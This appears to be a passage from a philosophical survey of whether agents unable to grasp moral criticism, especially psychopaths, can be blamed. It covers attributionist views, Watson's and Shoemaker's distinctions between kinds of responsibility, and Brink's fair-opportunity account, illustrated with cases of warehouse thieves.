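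Still, all the grounds allow people to blame the guard. He had the powers that Wallace requires, he could have held himself to the demand, and someone who walks out of a conversation knows the language. Harris is the harder case if the coldness his family described was complete, so that he understood moral criticism but could not be moved by it. Wallace would then have to exempt him, because Harris lacked the power to govern himself by moral reasons. Darwall would too, because on his view a person must be able to act on a demand as well as recognise it. McKenna's comparison with language suggests that Harris could still be blamed, since a fluent speaker who no longer cares what anyone thinks still means his insults.

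### The thieves again

In the warehouse case, these views agree about most of the thieves. The manager could properly blame the persuaded thief for what he took before he stopped. She could also blame the watched thief if he understands his colleague's claim but prefers the cash, even though it took a camera to stop him. If he cannot see that the claim has anything to do with him, he is exempt.

But the manager's mistake in blaming this last man depends on which ground is right. On Wallace's view, she wrongs him if she reproaches him or has other people shun him for lacking a regard he could not have had. She may still install the camera, and it is hard to see what the thief could complain of if she resents him in silence. Darwall would object even to silent resentment, because in resenting him she claims an authority he cannot recognise. On McKenna's view, she mistakes the theft for an expression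 of contempt, when it was no more an insult to the colleague than the tourist's syllables were.

They divide differently over the treated thief. Before the medication, he may have understood that stealing was wrong and been ashamed of it every evening. He could make the demand of himself and feel guilty for breaching it, so Macnamara would count him as eligible for blame. She compares eligibility to having the minimum qualification for a job, which does not guarantee getting the job. Wallace would exempt him from blame for the thefts if he had no power to resist, however well he understood the reasons against them. Darwall could say that the manager could not legitimately demand that he simply stop, but could demand that he see a doctor or pay the money back, because he could do those things. For McKenna, the manager can talk to him, and he can tell her that the thefts did not show how he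 regards his colleague.

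## The view that ill will is enough for blame

Wallace, Darwall and McKenna all ask what a wrongdoer could have understood, but the person he wronged may care more about what he thought of her. When the watched thief's colleague learns that he knew the money was hers and took it anyway, she learns how little she matters to him. If she later hears that no argument could ever have got through to him, she might pity him or give up on him, but this would not show that he thought better of her than she had supposed.

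T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert hold that someone is open to blame if his act expresses contempt or disregard for another person, whether or not he could have come to see what was wrong with it. They accept Strawson's idea that people resent ill will but reject Watson's requirement that the target of resentment be able to understand it as a demand. Their critic Levy (2005) calls them attributionists in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* because they base blame on attitudes attributable to an agent rather than on what the agent chose or could control.

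### Attitudes of one's own

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon thinks people are responsible for their judgement-sensitive attitudes even if they never chose them. These attitudes, such as political opinions or a sense of what is important, depend on what a person thinks there is reason to do or believe, so you can sensibly ask people to justify them, but not their height. Scanlon applies this view to people whom moral criticism cannot reach. Someone who is unable to see why injuring me should count against his action, he writes, "still holds that this doesn't count against it".

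Smith extends the idea to things people do without deciding to. She once forgot a friend's birthday, and both of them felt that she owed an apology. What we notice depends partly on what we care about, so if I never notice that my music is keeping you awake, that is some evidence, though weak, that I don't take your needs seriously. Smith makes an exception for people who are exhausted or under strain. Talbert adds the example of parents who forget a child in a hot car. Many of them seem to have cared about the child as much as any parent should. The inference is safer when someone knows what his act will do to another person, as the watched thief does.

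Levy doubts that the apology proves much. A man who steps on your foot in a crowded train says sorry to make clear that he meant nothing by it, and Smith may have been reassuring her friend in the same way. Levy also objects to the idea that we are responsible for our values because values are the kind of thing that reasons can change. If we discovered that most intelligent species in the galaxy could alter their height by judging that they should, he says, human beings would not become responsible for being short. Similarly, the fact that most people's values respond to reasons does not give control to someone whose values don't. This is a good objection to attributionists who appeal to control, but attributionists don't have to do so. They can say that the thief's values are his because he acts on them, whether or not he could revise them.

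Defenders of this view still have to say when an attitude is really the agent's own. Phineas Gage was a sober, hardworking man until an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull, after which he became dissolute and antisocial. On Scanlon's account, a brief change like this would not be attributable to Gage, but a permanent one is if he does not reject his new attitudes. Levy replies by imagining a neuroscientist who alters a man's character for the worse and can undo the operation. On Scanlon's account, the man's blame for what he does today would depend on whether she reverses the operation tomorrow. Scanlon could avoid this result by dropping the appeal to permanence, but he would then have trouble explaining why a short bout of mental illness excuses anyone.

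### Blame as a changed relationship

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), Scanlon argued in a later book, *Moral Dimensions* (2008), that to blame someone is to judge that his attitudes have impaired your relationship with him, and to revise your own attitudes and intentions towards him to match. The thief's colleague might stop trusting him, stop covering his shifts and stop being pleased when things go well for him. She can do all of this without telling him, and he need not understand why.

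Scanlon's account has trouble explaining blame between strangers. George Sher points out that most victims of car theft have never met the thief, so there seems to be no relationship for the thief to impair. Scanlon answers that all rational agents stand in a "moral relationship" to one another, but this may be too thin a relationship to explain why the victim is so angry. Susan Wolf objects that members of a hot-headed but loving family can blame each other loudly without damaging their relationships. Wallace complains that Scanlon "leaves the blame out of blame", because a person can revise a relationship without the hostility that makes blame hard to take.

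Wallace's complaint matters most for the agent who cannot take in moral criticism. Hardly anyone denies that the colleague may stop trusting such a man or doing him favours. If blame were only that, the people who exempt him from blame could agree with Scanlon, and there would be no dispute. They deny that it is appropriate to *resent* him, and Talbert directly defends the view that it is appropriate.

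### Knowing that it hurts

Talbert (2013), in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, uses the example of Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. When the uncle of Potter's rival George Bailey mislays $8,000, Potter keeps the money, hoping that Bailey's firm will collapse and that Bailey will be prosecuted for fraud. Suppose that Potter sincerely believes that this is permissible, and that he is not at fault for believing it.

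The philosopher Gideon Rosen would have to excuse him. Rosen argues that moral ignorance excuses a wrongdoer unless it results from something they did knowing it was wrong. His example is Bill, who lies to his wife because a bad moral education left him thinking that moral considerations have some weight but do not always win. Rosen has the wife reason that she cannot fault Bill for the lie because she cannot fault him for the values that led to it.

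Talbert thinks that she can reasonably be angry with Bill. He knows what he is doing to her and does it to save himself trouble, so he has treated her interest in hearing the truth as something he may ignore when it suits him. Perhaps nobody can blame him for coming to think this way, but he does, and she has good reason to object. The same goes for Bailey. Potter knew he was injuring Bailey and did not see this as a reason not to act, so his act expressed the judgement that Bailey's welfare does not matter much. Bailey's resentment expresses his disagreement with that judgement.

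This view explains why ignorance of ordinary facts usually excuses. A doctor who gives the wrong drug, believing it to be the best one, shows no contempt for the patient. The view also explains why people don't blame someone who injures an attacker in self-defence. She judges that his objections can be overlooked, but most people think she is right. Cases such as that of Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general, fall in between. His admirers say he fought out of loyalty to Virginia. Talbert suggests that this softens people's blame only because they see some value in loyalty. If Lee had fought purely out of racial hatred, his belief that he was doing right would have made little difference to them.

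Levy has argued that it is unfair to blame Potter, because nothing in Potter's own beliefs and desires gave him a reason to act better, and he could have done so only through a glitch in his reasoning. Talbert accepts this description of Potter, but he thinks that lack of control excuses people when it prevents an act from showing what they think of others, as compulsion does. Potter's act shows very clearly what he thinks of others. "The reasons that matter most for blame are our reasons", Talbert writes, meaning the reasons of the victim and those who sympathise with her. His account would also separate two of the thieves, since the watched thief expressed his view of his colleague, and the treated thief did not if he was acting on an urge that he hated and could not control.

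Potter may well be able to understand moral criticism, however, so his case shows at most that a wrongdoer can be blameworthy without being at fault for his moral mistake. It does not settle whether someone who cannot understand such criticism can be blameworthy. Talbert argued that such a person can be in a 2008 paper about psychopaths, and he restates and defends the argument in *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (2021). Philosophers use "psychopath" in this debate for an idealised figure, a generally rational person who is constitutionally unable to see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them. This person has no grasp of moral standing, so he cannot think that his victim's moral standing is no reason to stop. Talbert holds that he still shows contempt if he acts on a thought he can have, "your pain is no reason for me to stop".

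### Protest without a convert

If Talbert is right, the victim of an unreachable agent has something to resent, but telling the agent so may still seem pointless. The philosopher Bernard Williams compared blame to advice that comes too late. On his view, "you ought to have acted differently" means, roughly, that "you ought to" would have been good advice at the time, and advising someone to do what he cannot do is useless. Talbert replies that "ought" has other uses. When Bailey insists that Potter ought not to have done it, Bailey may be saying that he himself deserved better, which is true whatever Potter is able to take in. Bailey is protesting, and a protest does not have to change the mind of the person it is about. In Talbert's concentration camp example, the prisoners who condemned the guards were refusing to accept the guards' view of what their friends' lives were worth.

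Smith combines this idea with Scanlon's account. She holds that revising our attitudes towards a wrongdoer counts as blame only if we do it in protest. This partly answers Wallace, since a protest has a force that a quiet loss of trust lacks. It also helps to explain why people often stop blaming someone who already reproaches herself. Smith, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that the wrongdoer's self-reproach shows that she recognises the other person's standing, so there may be no challenge left to protest against. By the same reasoning, the challenge from an unreachable agent never goes away, because he will never reproach himself.

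One objection to treating blame as protest is that people usually protest out loud but often blame in silence. Another is that it is hard to define protest without mentioning blame, which would make the account circular. More importantly here, one can protest against an insult but not against a hailstorm, because a hailstorm does not deny that anybody matters. Even if Talbert and Smith don't need a listener who might be persuaded, they still need an agent who has denied that someone matters. Calling blame a protest therefore does not show that an agent incapable of caring about others can express disregard for them.

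### Why a true judgement cannot be unfair

Blame can hurt, and Wallace argued that it is unfair to expose someone to it if he lacks the power to act on moral reasons. In *The Force and Fairness of Blame*, Hieronymi (2004) thinks this argument works for some of the things people do when they blame, but not for the judgement central to blame.

Confronting, shunning and punishing someone are actions, so a person can ask beforehand whether they would be too harsh, and it may be unfair to address a demand to somebody who is unable to meet it. Judging that someone showed ill will is different because it means settling whether she did, and only evidence about what she did and why can settle that. The harm that the judgement would do to her is not evidence either way.

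Hieronymi imagines a coworker whose upbringing, which she did not choose, left her so competitive and insensitive that she constantly puts people down and cannot treat them with proper regard. It pains her that others think badly of her, but she cannot turn that pain into sensitivity. You see her put down a colleague and judge that she showed disregard. Someone who calls your judgement unfair because she can't help it still agrees that she showed disregard, and so gives you no reason to doubt the judgement. You could try to manage your mind by not thinking about her or by deceiving yourself, but neither would give you a reason to change it.

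To test whether you should manage your mind, Hieronymi supposes that you have a pill that would make you forget the judgement with no side effects. If you had stumbled on private information about the coworker, you might owe it to her to take the pill, but it seems absurd that you owe it to her to forget how she treated someone in front of you. Similarly, it may be unfair that a person's childhood made her unreliable, but it is not unfair of her friends to distrust her once they know that she is.

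Hieronymi thinks the judgement hurts because people care about relationships of mutual regard, and if a judgement of ill will is true, one of these relationships has broken down. She extends the argument to resentment, which she thinks involves several judgements. The resentful person also judges that she deserves regard, that the wrong is serious, and that the wrongdoer's will matters. If any of these judgements is false, the resentment is inaccurate, but that does not by itself make it unfair.

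Not everyone agrees that resentment consists of judgements. A robber may see that his partner is treating a victim with contempt, and admire how well he does it rather than resent him. Hanna Pickard adds that people sometimes go on blaming someone they know to be blameless. If resentment includes a hostile feeling as well as judgements, it might burden its target and so need its own justification. Wallace could then raise his question about fairness again, although unspoken resentment would still be a difficulty for him. If Hieronymi is right, the colleague who resents the watched thief is not being unfair, as long as her judgements about him are correct.

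She might be wrong about him. Hieronymi's argument doesn't help Scanlon and Talbert here, because it assumes that the wrongdoer really showed disregard. Hieronymi also accepts that resentment lapses altogether if you discover that you are facing "a brute or a thing". Scanlon and Talbert's view therefore depends on whether an agent who cannot have regard for others can show disregard for them.

### Disrespect or only no respect

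Dana Nelkin argued in a 2015 paper that a psychopath cannot show ill will. She accepts that he fails to respect the people he hurts, but sees a large gap between failing to respect someone and disrespecting her. Her argument, which Talbert sets out in detail, borrows a creature from Watson called Psychlops. It can make only very simple judgements, such as that the flavour of something is a reason to eat it. If Psychlops eats someone, its behaviour implies that the lethal effect on her does not matter. Yet Watson thinks that it is "too simple a creature to be malicious, as distinct from ferocious". Nelkin concludes that a judgement that leaves a person's interests out is not enough for ill will.

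Watson himself did not take the argument further. Human psychopaths, he says, are far more sophisticated than Psychlops. They live among other people as colleagues and relatives, and can oppose someone's aims just because they are hers. Nelkin doubts that an agent with no capacity at all to see other people's interests as reasons can show more ill will than Psychlops, however clever he is in other respects.

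Nelkin supports this with a comparison to kindness. Someone with no moral understanding might enjoy beer, cigarettes, car chases and the sight of other people having a good time. He often gives people pleasure because he likes to watch it. Nelkin says that he is not kind, since he does nothing for anybody's sake. By the same reasoning, someone who causes pain because he likes to watch it is not cruel. To be cruel, he would also have to think, for example, that his victim's moral standing is not a good enough reason to stop. The legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell, found this argument the most compelling in the paper.

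Talbert replies by imagining a more attractive version of the man, who enjoys opera, poetry and wine with dinner, and delights in giving people pleasures that are good for them in the long run. He still does not act out of love, and his friends might wish that he did. But he is drawn to something worthwhile, and some gratitude towards him seems appropriate, just as we still thank a stranger for a favour after learning that he enjoyed doing it. If this man is close enough to kind to warrant something like gratitude, then the man who enjoys causing pain is close enough to cruel to warrant something like resentment.

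Talbert could also have rejected the comparison. Kindness requires aiming at the other person's good for her own sake. It is not obvious that cruelty requires a matching aim, and Nelkin admits she is unsure what that aim would be. People call a man callous because something is missing in him, since another person's suffering made no difference to him. Nelkin would answer that something is missing in Psychlops too, and she would be right that Talbert still needs to explain the difference between Psychlops and the callous man.

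Talbert also has a fallback argument. If resentment, strictly speaking, includes the thought that the wrongdoer could have recognised the moral reasons against what he did, then it is out of place towards a psychopath. But Talbert thinks there is a closely related emotion that involves only the thought that a rational agent deliberately and unjustifiably set himself against my interests. That thought can be true of a psychopath, and having the emotion would feel very much like blaming him. Talbert would then have to give up the word "resentment", but he could keep most of his view. It would still be disputed whether the second emotion is a kind of blame or only a kind of hatred, and an argument about what resentment includes cannot settle that.

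Talbert's strongest reply to Nelkin is that many ordinary wrongdoers, like psychopaths, do not notice the moral claims they violate. Nelkin argues that a psychopath cannot be indifferent in the way that matters, because a person has to notice a moral claim before she can fail to care about it. Talbert imagines two people who each knowingly injure you to get what they want, without thinking about whether you have a claim against them. The first could have thought about it, but the second, a psychopath, could not. If contempt requires a person to grasp a moral claim and reject it, then neither has shown contempt, and many thoughtless people escape serious blame. If contempt does not require this, then Nelkin has to explain how an ability that the first person did not use made her act contemptuous.

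Smith's example of loud music suggests how she might distinguish psychopaths from morally competent people. A neighbour who can hear but never notices that his music keeps you awake probably doesn't care much about you. If he is deaf, his failure to notice tells you nothing about what he cares about, because he could not have heard the music. Similarly, a morally competent person who never considers your claim shows that it is not important to her, because she would have considered it if it were. A psychopath's failure to consider it doesn't show this, because he could not have considered it anyway.

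Talbert can answer by pointing out that the deaf neighbour does not know he is disturbing you, whereas the psychopath knows he is hurting you. Talbert thinks that knowing about your pain is enough for someone to be able to slight you. Nelkin thinks the person must also understand that your pain is a reason not to hurt you.

### Levy's argument from content

Levy agrees with Nelkin, at first because of how Scanlon describes the wrongdoer. Scanlon had written that a wrongdoer of this kind ignores or flouts what he owes to others. Levy replies that nobody can ignore or flout a requirement he does not grasp. On his view, a psychopath challenges your moral standing only in the sense that a tsunami does. Levy imagines that plants can suffer and that nobody knows it. We would do great harm whenever we walked on the grass, but we would not be showing contempt for it.

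Talbert points out that the people in this example don't know that grass feels anything. To resemble Potter, they would have to know that each step causes it pain and walk on it anyway because they think its pain does not matter. Talbert thinks they would then be open to blame. This reply succeeds against the example, but it does not address Levy's point about flouting a requirement.

Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, makes a better case because he accepts for the sake of argument that blame responds to the attitudes an act expresses, and then asks what those attitudes can be about. The content of an action, as Levy uses the term, depends on what the agent intends and on the facts the agent is aware of and treats as possibly relevant. Its moral content is highest when a person acts for moral reasons, lower when he disregards moral reasons he is aware of, and lowest when they do not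 occur to him even as something to set aside. On his view, the less moral content an act has, the weaker people's reactions to it should be.

Levy compares the psychopath to an anthropologist who lives among people whose rules she can describe accurately but does not accept. If she breaks one of their rules, she does not defy morality, because she thinks the rule binds only those who believe in it. He suggests that a psychopath sees all rules against causing distress this way. If a psychopath lived in a slave society and did not bother to help catch a runaway, nobody would say he had defied morality, although he had broken a rule his neighbours thought was moral. Breaking a rule that really is moral is no different from his point of view.

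Unlike the anthropologist, the psychopath knows that he is hurting somebody. To make the comparison fit, Levy has to set aside a reason the anthropologist would normally have not to break the villagers' rules, which is that it would upset them. Levy asks us to ignore this because the psychopath recognises no such reason. But if she broke a taboo for her own convenience, knowing how distressed the villagers would be, they would resent her lack of concern for them, and whether she accepted the taboo would hardly matter. The comparison shows that a psychopath may not be defying morality, but Talbert said that he shows contempt for a person, not that he defies morality.

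Levy's second argument starts from the idea that harming a person, unlike harming an animal, partly consists of interfering with her plans and her life over time. He argues that nobody can intend that kind of harm without understanding what it is to have such a life, which requires the ability to project oneself into one's own past and future. He cites evidence that some psychopaths do this poorly. One told an interviewer that he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. If Levy is right, this man intended to hurt his victims, but not to hurt them *as* persons.

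This argument threatens Talbert's view more than the anthropologist does, because it implies that the victim is wrong about what the act meant. But it supports only a reduction in blame. A man who tortures a dog intends to hurt something he does not see as a person, and people are rightly angry with him. Levy concludes that many psychopaths deserve less blame, that some might deserve none, and that the argument may not reduce blame at all for those who plan well. He also assumes, without defending it here, that blame should vary with moral content. The argument also does not cover every agent whom moral criticism cannot reach. For example, the watched thief may know that his colleague is saving for a house and that he has set her back by a year, and still not see why that should matter to him.

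### Bears and children

A bear that mauls George Bailey has not shown contempt for him. Talbert agrees, and says in a footnote that we cannot meaningfully attribute to the bear the judgement that George's injuries don't matter. He allows that animals may respond to some reasons, but says their behaviour lacks the significance of behaviour by beings who make evaluative judgements about most of what they do. In his reply to Nelkin, Talbert adds that psychopaths weigh reasons across the whole range of human life, as other people do, and can reflectively endorse the pain they cause.

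It is not clear why this range should matter. Suppose that Psychlops learned chess, law and accountancy, but took no more account of other people's pain than before. Its attitude to my death would be the same. If it was only ferocious before, learning these things does not seem to make it malicious. Talbert needs something that connects an agent's general intelligence to this particular judgement about the victim.

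He could say that a more sophisticated agent can consider the victim's interests as a possible reason and dismiss them. The bear never considers whether George's pain is a reason to stop. The watched thief knows that his colleague thinks her need for the money is a reason to leave it alone, and that nearly everyone agrees with her, but he decides that it is no reason for him. He can reject her claim without being capable of caring about her, just as someone who has never felt the appeal of a religion can still reject its commandments.

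This condition excludes the bear and the original Psychlops, and it does not require the capacity for regard that Nelkin insists on. It is stricter than Talbert's, because he thinks it is enough to know that one is causing pain and to carry on. Some unreachable agents meet it, because they understand that other people offer their interests as reasons and they dismiss those reasons. Others may treat people's interests only as facts that help predict behaviour, for example that the colleague will cry or call the manager. An agent of the second sort never recognised her claim as a claim, so he has not dismissed it, and it is hard to see how he has shown her more contempt than the bear showed George.

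Young children are a harder problem for Talbert than bears. A five-year-old who bites his sister to get a toy knows that it hurts, wants the toy more, and may have heard many times that her pain is a reason not to bite. He seems to meet both Talbert's conditions and the stricter one, but adults do not resent him as they would resent another adult. Talbert might say that the child's judgements are not yet settled enough to count as his view of his sister. Hieronymi can say that a child's will does not yet have the importance of an adult's. But neither answer explains why an adult whose moral understanding never grew beyond the child's should be any more open to resentment. Watson's explanation, that the child does not yet fully understand what others demand of him, also applies to such an adult.

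## The view that such agents are responsible in one sense and not another

Philosophers who exempt the watched thief and philosophers who blame him may both be right, if they mean different things by "responsible". Wallace asks whether it is fair to hold the thief to a demand he cannot understand, while Scanlon asks what the theft shows about the thief's attitude to his colleague. Perhaps these questions concern two kinds of responsibility, and the thief has only one. Gary Watson drew such a distinction in his 1996 essay "Two Faces of Responsibility".

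### Watson's two faces

Watson was replying to the philosopher Susan Wolf, whose argument is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. Wolf criticised theories, including an early one of Watson's, on which people are responsible for whatever expresses their real selves (roughly, their values). She imagined JoJo, whose father is a sadistic dictator and brings him up to be the same. JoJo tortures his subjects and is happy to be the sort of person who does. His acts express his real self, but his upbringing has left him unable to see that they are wrong, and Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible for them. She concluded that real-self theories capture only a superficial kind of responsibility.

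Watson answered that these theories describe one important kind of responsibility, attributability, but leave out another, accountability. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses ends and values that he has adopted, and others may then judge him by it. Watson calls such judgements "aretaic", from the Greek word for excellence, because they concern virtues and vices. Someone is accountable if others may demand certain conduct of him and respond adversely when he falls short.

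Watson illustrates the difference with a story from Peter van Inwagen. A colleague of van Inwagen's had written that nobody is morally responsible for anything, but when someone stole his books, he called it a shoddy thing to do. Van Inwagen thought this inconsistent. Watson thinks the colleague could find fault with the thief without believing that the thief deserved bad treatment. The colleague could consistently deny accountability, but he could not deny responsibility altogether, because calling the theft shoddy attributes it to the thief.

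Lack of control matters to each kind of responsibility for a different reason. Accountability exposes people to sanctions, which are unfair unless they had a reasonable opportunity to avoid them. Judging someone's character raises no such question of fairness. If a hypnotist made a man steal, the theft is not evidence that he is dishonest, because it did not come from his own ends. But a theft that did come from his own ends would reflect badly on him even if he never had a chance to become a better person.

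The distinction helps with the case of Robert Harris, a murderer whose childhood makes readers ambivalent about him. They can think him cruel and still doubt that it is fair to make him answer for it. The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a set of notes on Watson's essay, questions whether this doubt is about fairness, since it is unclear what it means to have suffered too much already. The notes also object that blame is not a sanction if its target is dead or indifferent to other people's indignation. This second objection is serious here because an agent whom criticism cannot reach may not care what others feel about him. Fairness would then give nobody a reason to withhold indignation, and Watson would have to rely on his earlier argument that a demand must be addressed to someone who can understand it.

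### Shoemaker's three kinds

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added a third kind of responsibility and used psychopaths as a test case. He developed the view in his 2015 book *Responsibility from the Margins*, which Talbert (2016) describes in a review of the same name. Shoemaker thinks Strawson's followers were wrong to treat quality of will as a single thing. People care about what someone is like, how he judges, and how he regards them, and an agent may be able to show one of these but not another.

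On this scheme, attributability concerns character. It requires lasting cares or commitments, which small children and most animals may lack, but it does not require moral competence. The fitting responses are admiration and disdain, where disdain includes contempt and even hatred.

Answerability concerns judgement. Other people can ask an answerable agent why he did something instead of not doing it. To have a real answer, he must have been able to see the facts that counted against doing it as reasons and compare them with his reasons for doing it. The fitting response to a bad judgement is disapproval from others and regret from the agent himself, who can wish he had chosen differently.

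Accountability concerns regard for others and requires empathy, by which Shoemaker means the ability to see what matters to another person as a possible reason, or to feel something of what she feels. The fitting response to poor regard is a kind of anger that includes a demand that the offender take up the victim's point of view and acknowledge what he did to her.

Someone can be responsible in one of these ways but not another. Shoemaker suggests that some autistic adults can compare reasons well enough to be answerable but have too much difficulty with empathy to be accountable. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may be accountable but not answerable, because she is poor at weighing options but able to feel what she has done to someone. A person who hurts you on a whim may show too little regard for you without revealing anything about his character. Whether or not Shoemaker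 describes each group correctly, the cases are good evidence for his scheme, because they could not be placed on a single scale from less to more responsible.

A psychopath, on this view, is open to disdain for his cruelty. He is not answerable for ignoring his victim's interests, because he has serious trouble seeing them as reasons at all, and he is not accountable, because he cannot give the acknowledgement that anger demands. The same reasoning gives these results for the warehouse:

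| | Attributable (disdain) | Answerable (a demand for reasons) | Accountable (anger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watched thief who understands and refuses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watched thief who cannot take criticism up | Yes | Only in part | No |
| Treated thief, if he hated an urge he could not resist | No | No | No |

The unreachable thief is partly answerable, because he can compare some reasons. The manager could sensibly ask why he risked his job for such a small sum, and he might regret it. But she could not sensibly ask why he put the cash before his colleague's claim, because that claim was never a reason he could weigh.

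### Whether the scheme settles the dispute

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Scanlon and Talbert claim to give the conditions for accountability in Watson's sense, and they hold that attributability is enough to meet them. The scheme therefore doesn't end their disagreement with Wallace, as it would if they claimed only that an unreachable agent can have a bad character. Talbert thinks that the colleague may *resent* the unreachable thief, so he would change the "No" in the table's last column to "Yes". The only reason in the scheme against this change is Shoemaker's account of anger.

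That account is open to doubt. Talbert again proposes a kind of anger that is simply a response to cruelty and needs no answer. Shoemaker can reply, much as Watson did, that even a hardened member of the Mafia may still have a dormant capacity for empathy that a psychopath lacks. But people who are angry with such a man seldom expect to awaken his empathy.

The remaining disagreement between Shoemaker and Talbert is also smaller than it looks. Shoemaker already accepts that the victim of a psychopath may feel contempt, abhorrence and hatred, and he says he does not want to dictate what emotions are called. If she may hate the man who hurt her, it is not obvious what she loses by being told that she may not be angry with him. On Shoemaker's view, she loses the expectation of an answer, which Talbert never thought she needed.

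In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker that borrows his title, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Shoemaker had supported the distinction between answerability and accountability with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In one, Martha drops hints every year about an anniversary present, but George misses them and brings her carnations, her least favourite flowers, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker took her to be holding him answerable in the first story and accountable in the second.

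Smith replies that the affairs are simply worse. To show this, she changes the first story so that Martha finally loses her temper and asks George why he bothers with the carnations. George has not changed, so Martha's new reaction cannot have given him a new kind of responsibility. Smith is right about these stories, since George has the same abilities in both. Her argument does not affect the cases in Shoemaker's later book, where people have different abilities and only some responses seem to suit them.

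### Not feeling and not understanding

Shoemaker's verdict on psychopaths depends on what exactly they lack. In a second 2011 paper, *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Shoemaker argued in effect that psychopaths have an emotional deficit that makes them insensitive to moral reasons, and that they are therefore not morally responsible. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, replied that both the deficit and the insensitivity are ambiguous.

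A psychopath might fail to feel what other people feel, or fail to understand it. Similarly, he might know of a moral reason and be unmoved by it, or he might be unaware of it. He might be unaware of it because he does not know the relevant fact, for instance that a woman does not consent to something, or because he knows the fact but does not realise that it is a reason to stop.

Shoemaker says that psychopaths have only the first deficit, in feeling. Finlay thinks this creates a dilemma. If psychopaths are unaware of moral reasons, they have a plausible exemption, but a lack of feeling does not explain why they are unaware, since a man who understands that his victim is terrified should be able to work out why people object to what he is doing. If psychopaths are aware of moral reasons and merely unmoved, a lack of feeling does explain their condition. But then exempting them seems too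 lenient, since being unmoved by a moral reason is hardly an excuse for ignoring it.

Shoemaker could reply that recognising a reason partly consists in giving it weight in one's decisions. A man unmoved by his victim's terror would then not have recognised it as a reason, however well he understood it. Finlay answers with experiments in which psychopaths gave moral verdicts close to other people's but often explained them oddly. He thinks they were trying to imitate ordinary people's answers, because they give other people's welfare no weight in their own lives. Someone who understood other people's emotions ought to be good at this imitation, so Finlay concludes that psychopaths' understanding is impaired too, though he notes that other researchers dispute the findings.

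In correspondence, Shoemaker accepted a comparison with people blind from birth, who know that the sky is blue but not what blue looks like. Finlay thinks the comparison is fair, but that it describes a deficit in understanding and Shoemaker should say so. Whether an agent lacks understanding also matters for the watched thief, because the case for exempting him is weaker if he fully understands why his colleague is upset but is unmoved than if he cannot see why the money matters to her.

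Shoemaker had argued that psychopaths may be criminally but not morally responsible, since they can obey the law out of self-interest. Finlay, partly "for the sake of being contrary", sketches the opposite conclusion, that they may be morally but not criminally responsible. It might be enough for moral responsibility that someone does wrong intentionally, knows the facts that make it wrong and has no false belief that would excuse him. Blaming him is then a negative judgement of his character, which is not unfair. But psychopaths often neglect their own futures as well as other people's interests, so threats may not deter them well, and it is arguably unjust to punish people for what they never had the power to avoid.

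Distinguishing between kinds of responsibility removes most of the disagreement between Finlay and Shoemaker. Finlay's "moral responsibility" is close to Shoemaker's "attributability", and Finlay reports that Shoemaker agreed with his remarks as applied to accountability. They may still differ about how well psychopaths respond to threats, which is a question for psychologists.

The distinction between these senses of responsibility can have large consequences in court. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, agrees that psychopaths' acts are attributable to them but holds that criminal punishment requires accountability, which he thinks they lack. He thinks courts should find them not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them in secure facilities for management and treatment. Courts would then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards them, though everyone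 involved could still call them cruel.

### A fair opportunity to behave well

David Brink accepts that accountability must be fair but doubts that holding psychopaths accountable is unfair. In *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy* (Brink 2013), he argues that people are responsible for a wrong if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it. This requires freedom from pressures such as a robber's threats, as well as what he calls normative competence, which consists of a cognitive capacity to tell right from wrong and a volitional capacity to act on that knowledge. A serious impairment of either capacity gives someone an excuse.

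Brink thinks an exemption is just an excuse that covers most of what a person does, or covers it for a long time. Competence comes in degrees, so people can be partly excused. Criminal courts in the United States mostly have to treat a defendant as either sane or insane, but the rest of us can blame someone less without excusing him entirely.

Brink holds that to be competent enough to be responsible, someone must *regularly* recognise good reasons and act on them, though he deliberately leaves "regularly" vague. If responsible people had to respond to every good reason, no wrongdoer would be responsible, since doing wrong is itself a failure to respond. Responding in one extreme situation is not enough either, because a woman with severe agoraphobia would then be responsible for staying indoors merely because she would go out to escape certain death.

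Brink then denies that anyone needs empathy to know what is wrong. A driver who cannot tell red from green can still obey traffic lights, because he knows that red is at the top. Similarly, someone who does not feel other people's pain can learn from them that assault is wrong. He may find this harder than most people, but not so hard that he has no fair chance. On volition, Brink thinks a defender of psychopaths would have to show that they can't conform, when the evidence may show only that they won't. They often behave well with new acquaintances and when they know someone is watching. He concludes that nobody has yet made a good case for excusing them, though new evidence could change that.

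The comparison with the colour-blind driver gives Brink's view less support than it needs. A colour-blind driver has the same reason to stop as everyone else, since he does not want to kill anybody, and lacks only the usual way of telling when to stop. The unreachable thief is more like a driver who knows which light is red but cannot see why he should stop at it unless police are nearby. The thief behaves well when he is watched, but this shows only that he can respond to a camera. It leaves open whether he can respond to his colleague's claim.

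Brink could reply that the thief has a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing if he knows that stealing is forbidden and is able not to steal. Someone could then be accountable even if moral criticism will never reach him. Wallace would repeat that the manager is demanding respect as well as honest behaviour.

Brink adds that people who are responsible for their own incompetence cannot use it as an excuse. If the treated thief's medication works, and he stops taking it while he is well enough to know what will happen, the urge to steal does not excuse him when he steals again.

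### Accountable without being morally responsible

In *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, Erick Ramirez accepts that psychopaths are blind to moral reasons, and that it is therefore unfair to resent them or demand that they feel guilty. But he thinks other people may still hold them accountable through hatred, disgust and contempt, which he says respond to evaluations that need not be moral. He adopts Talbert's idea that a psychopath can judge that nothing about a victim counts against an attack, and he thinks this judgement is contemptible even if the psychopath cannot see why.

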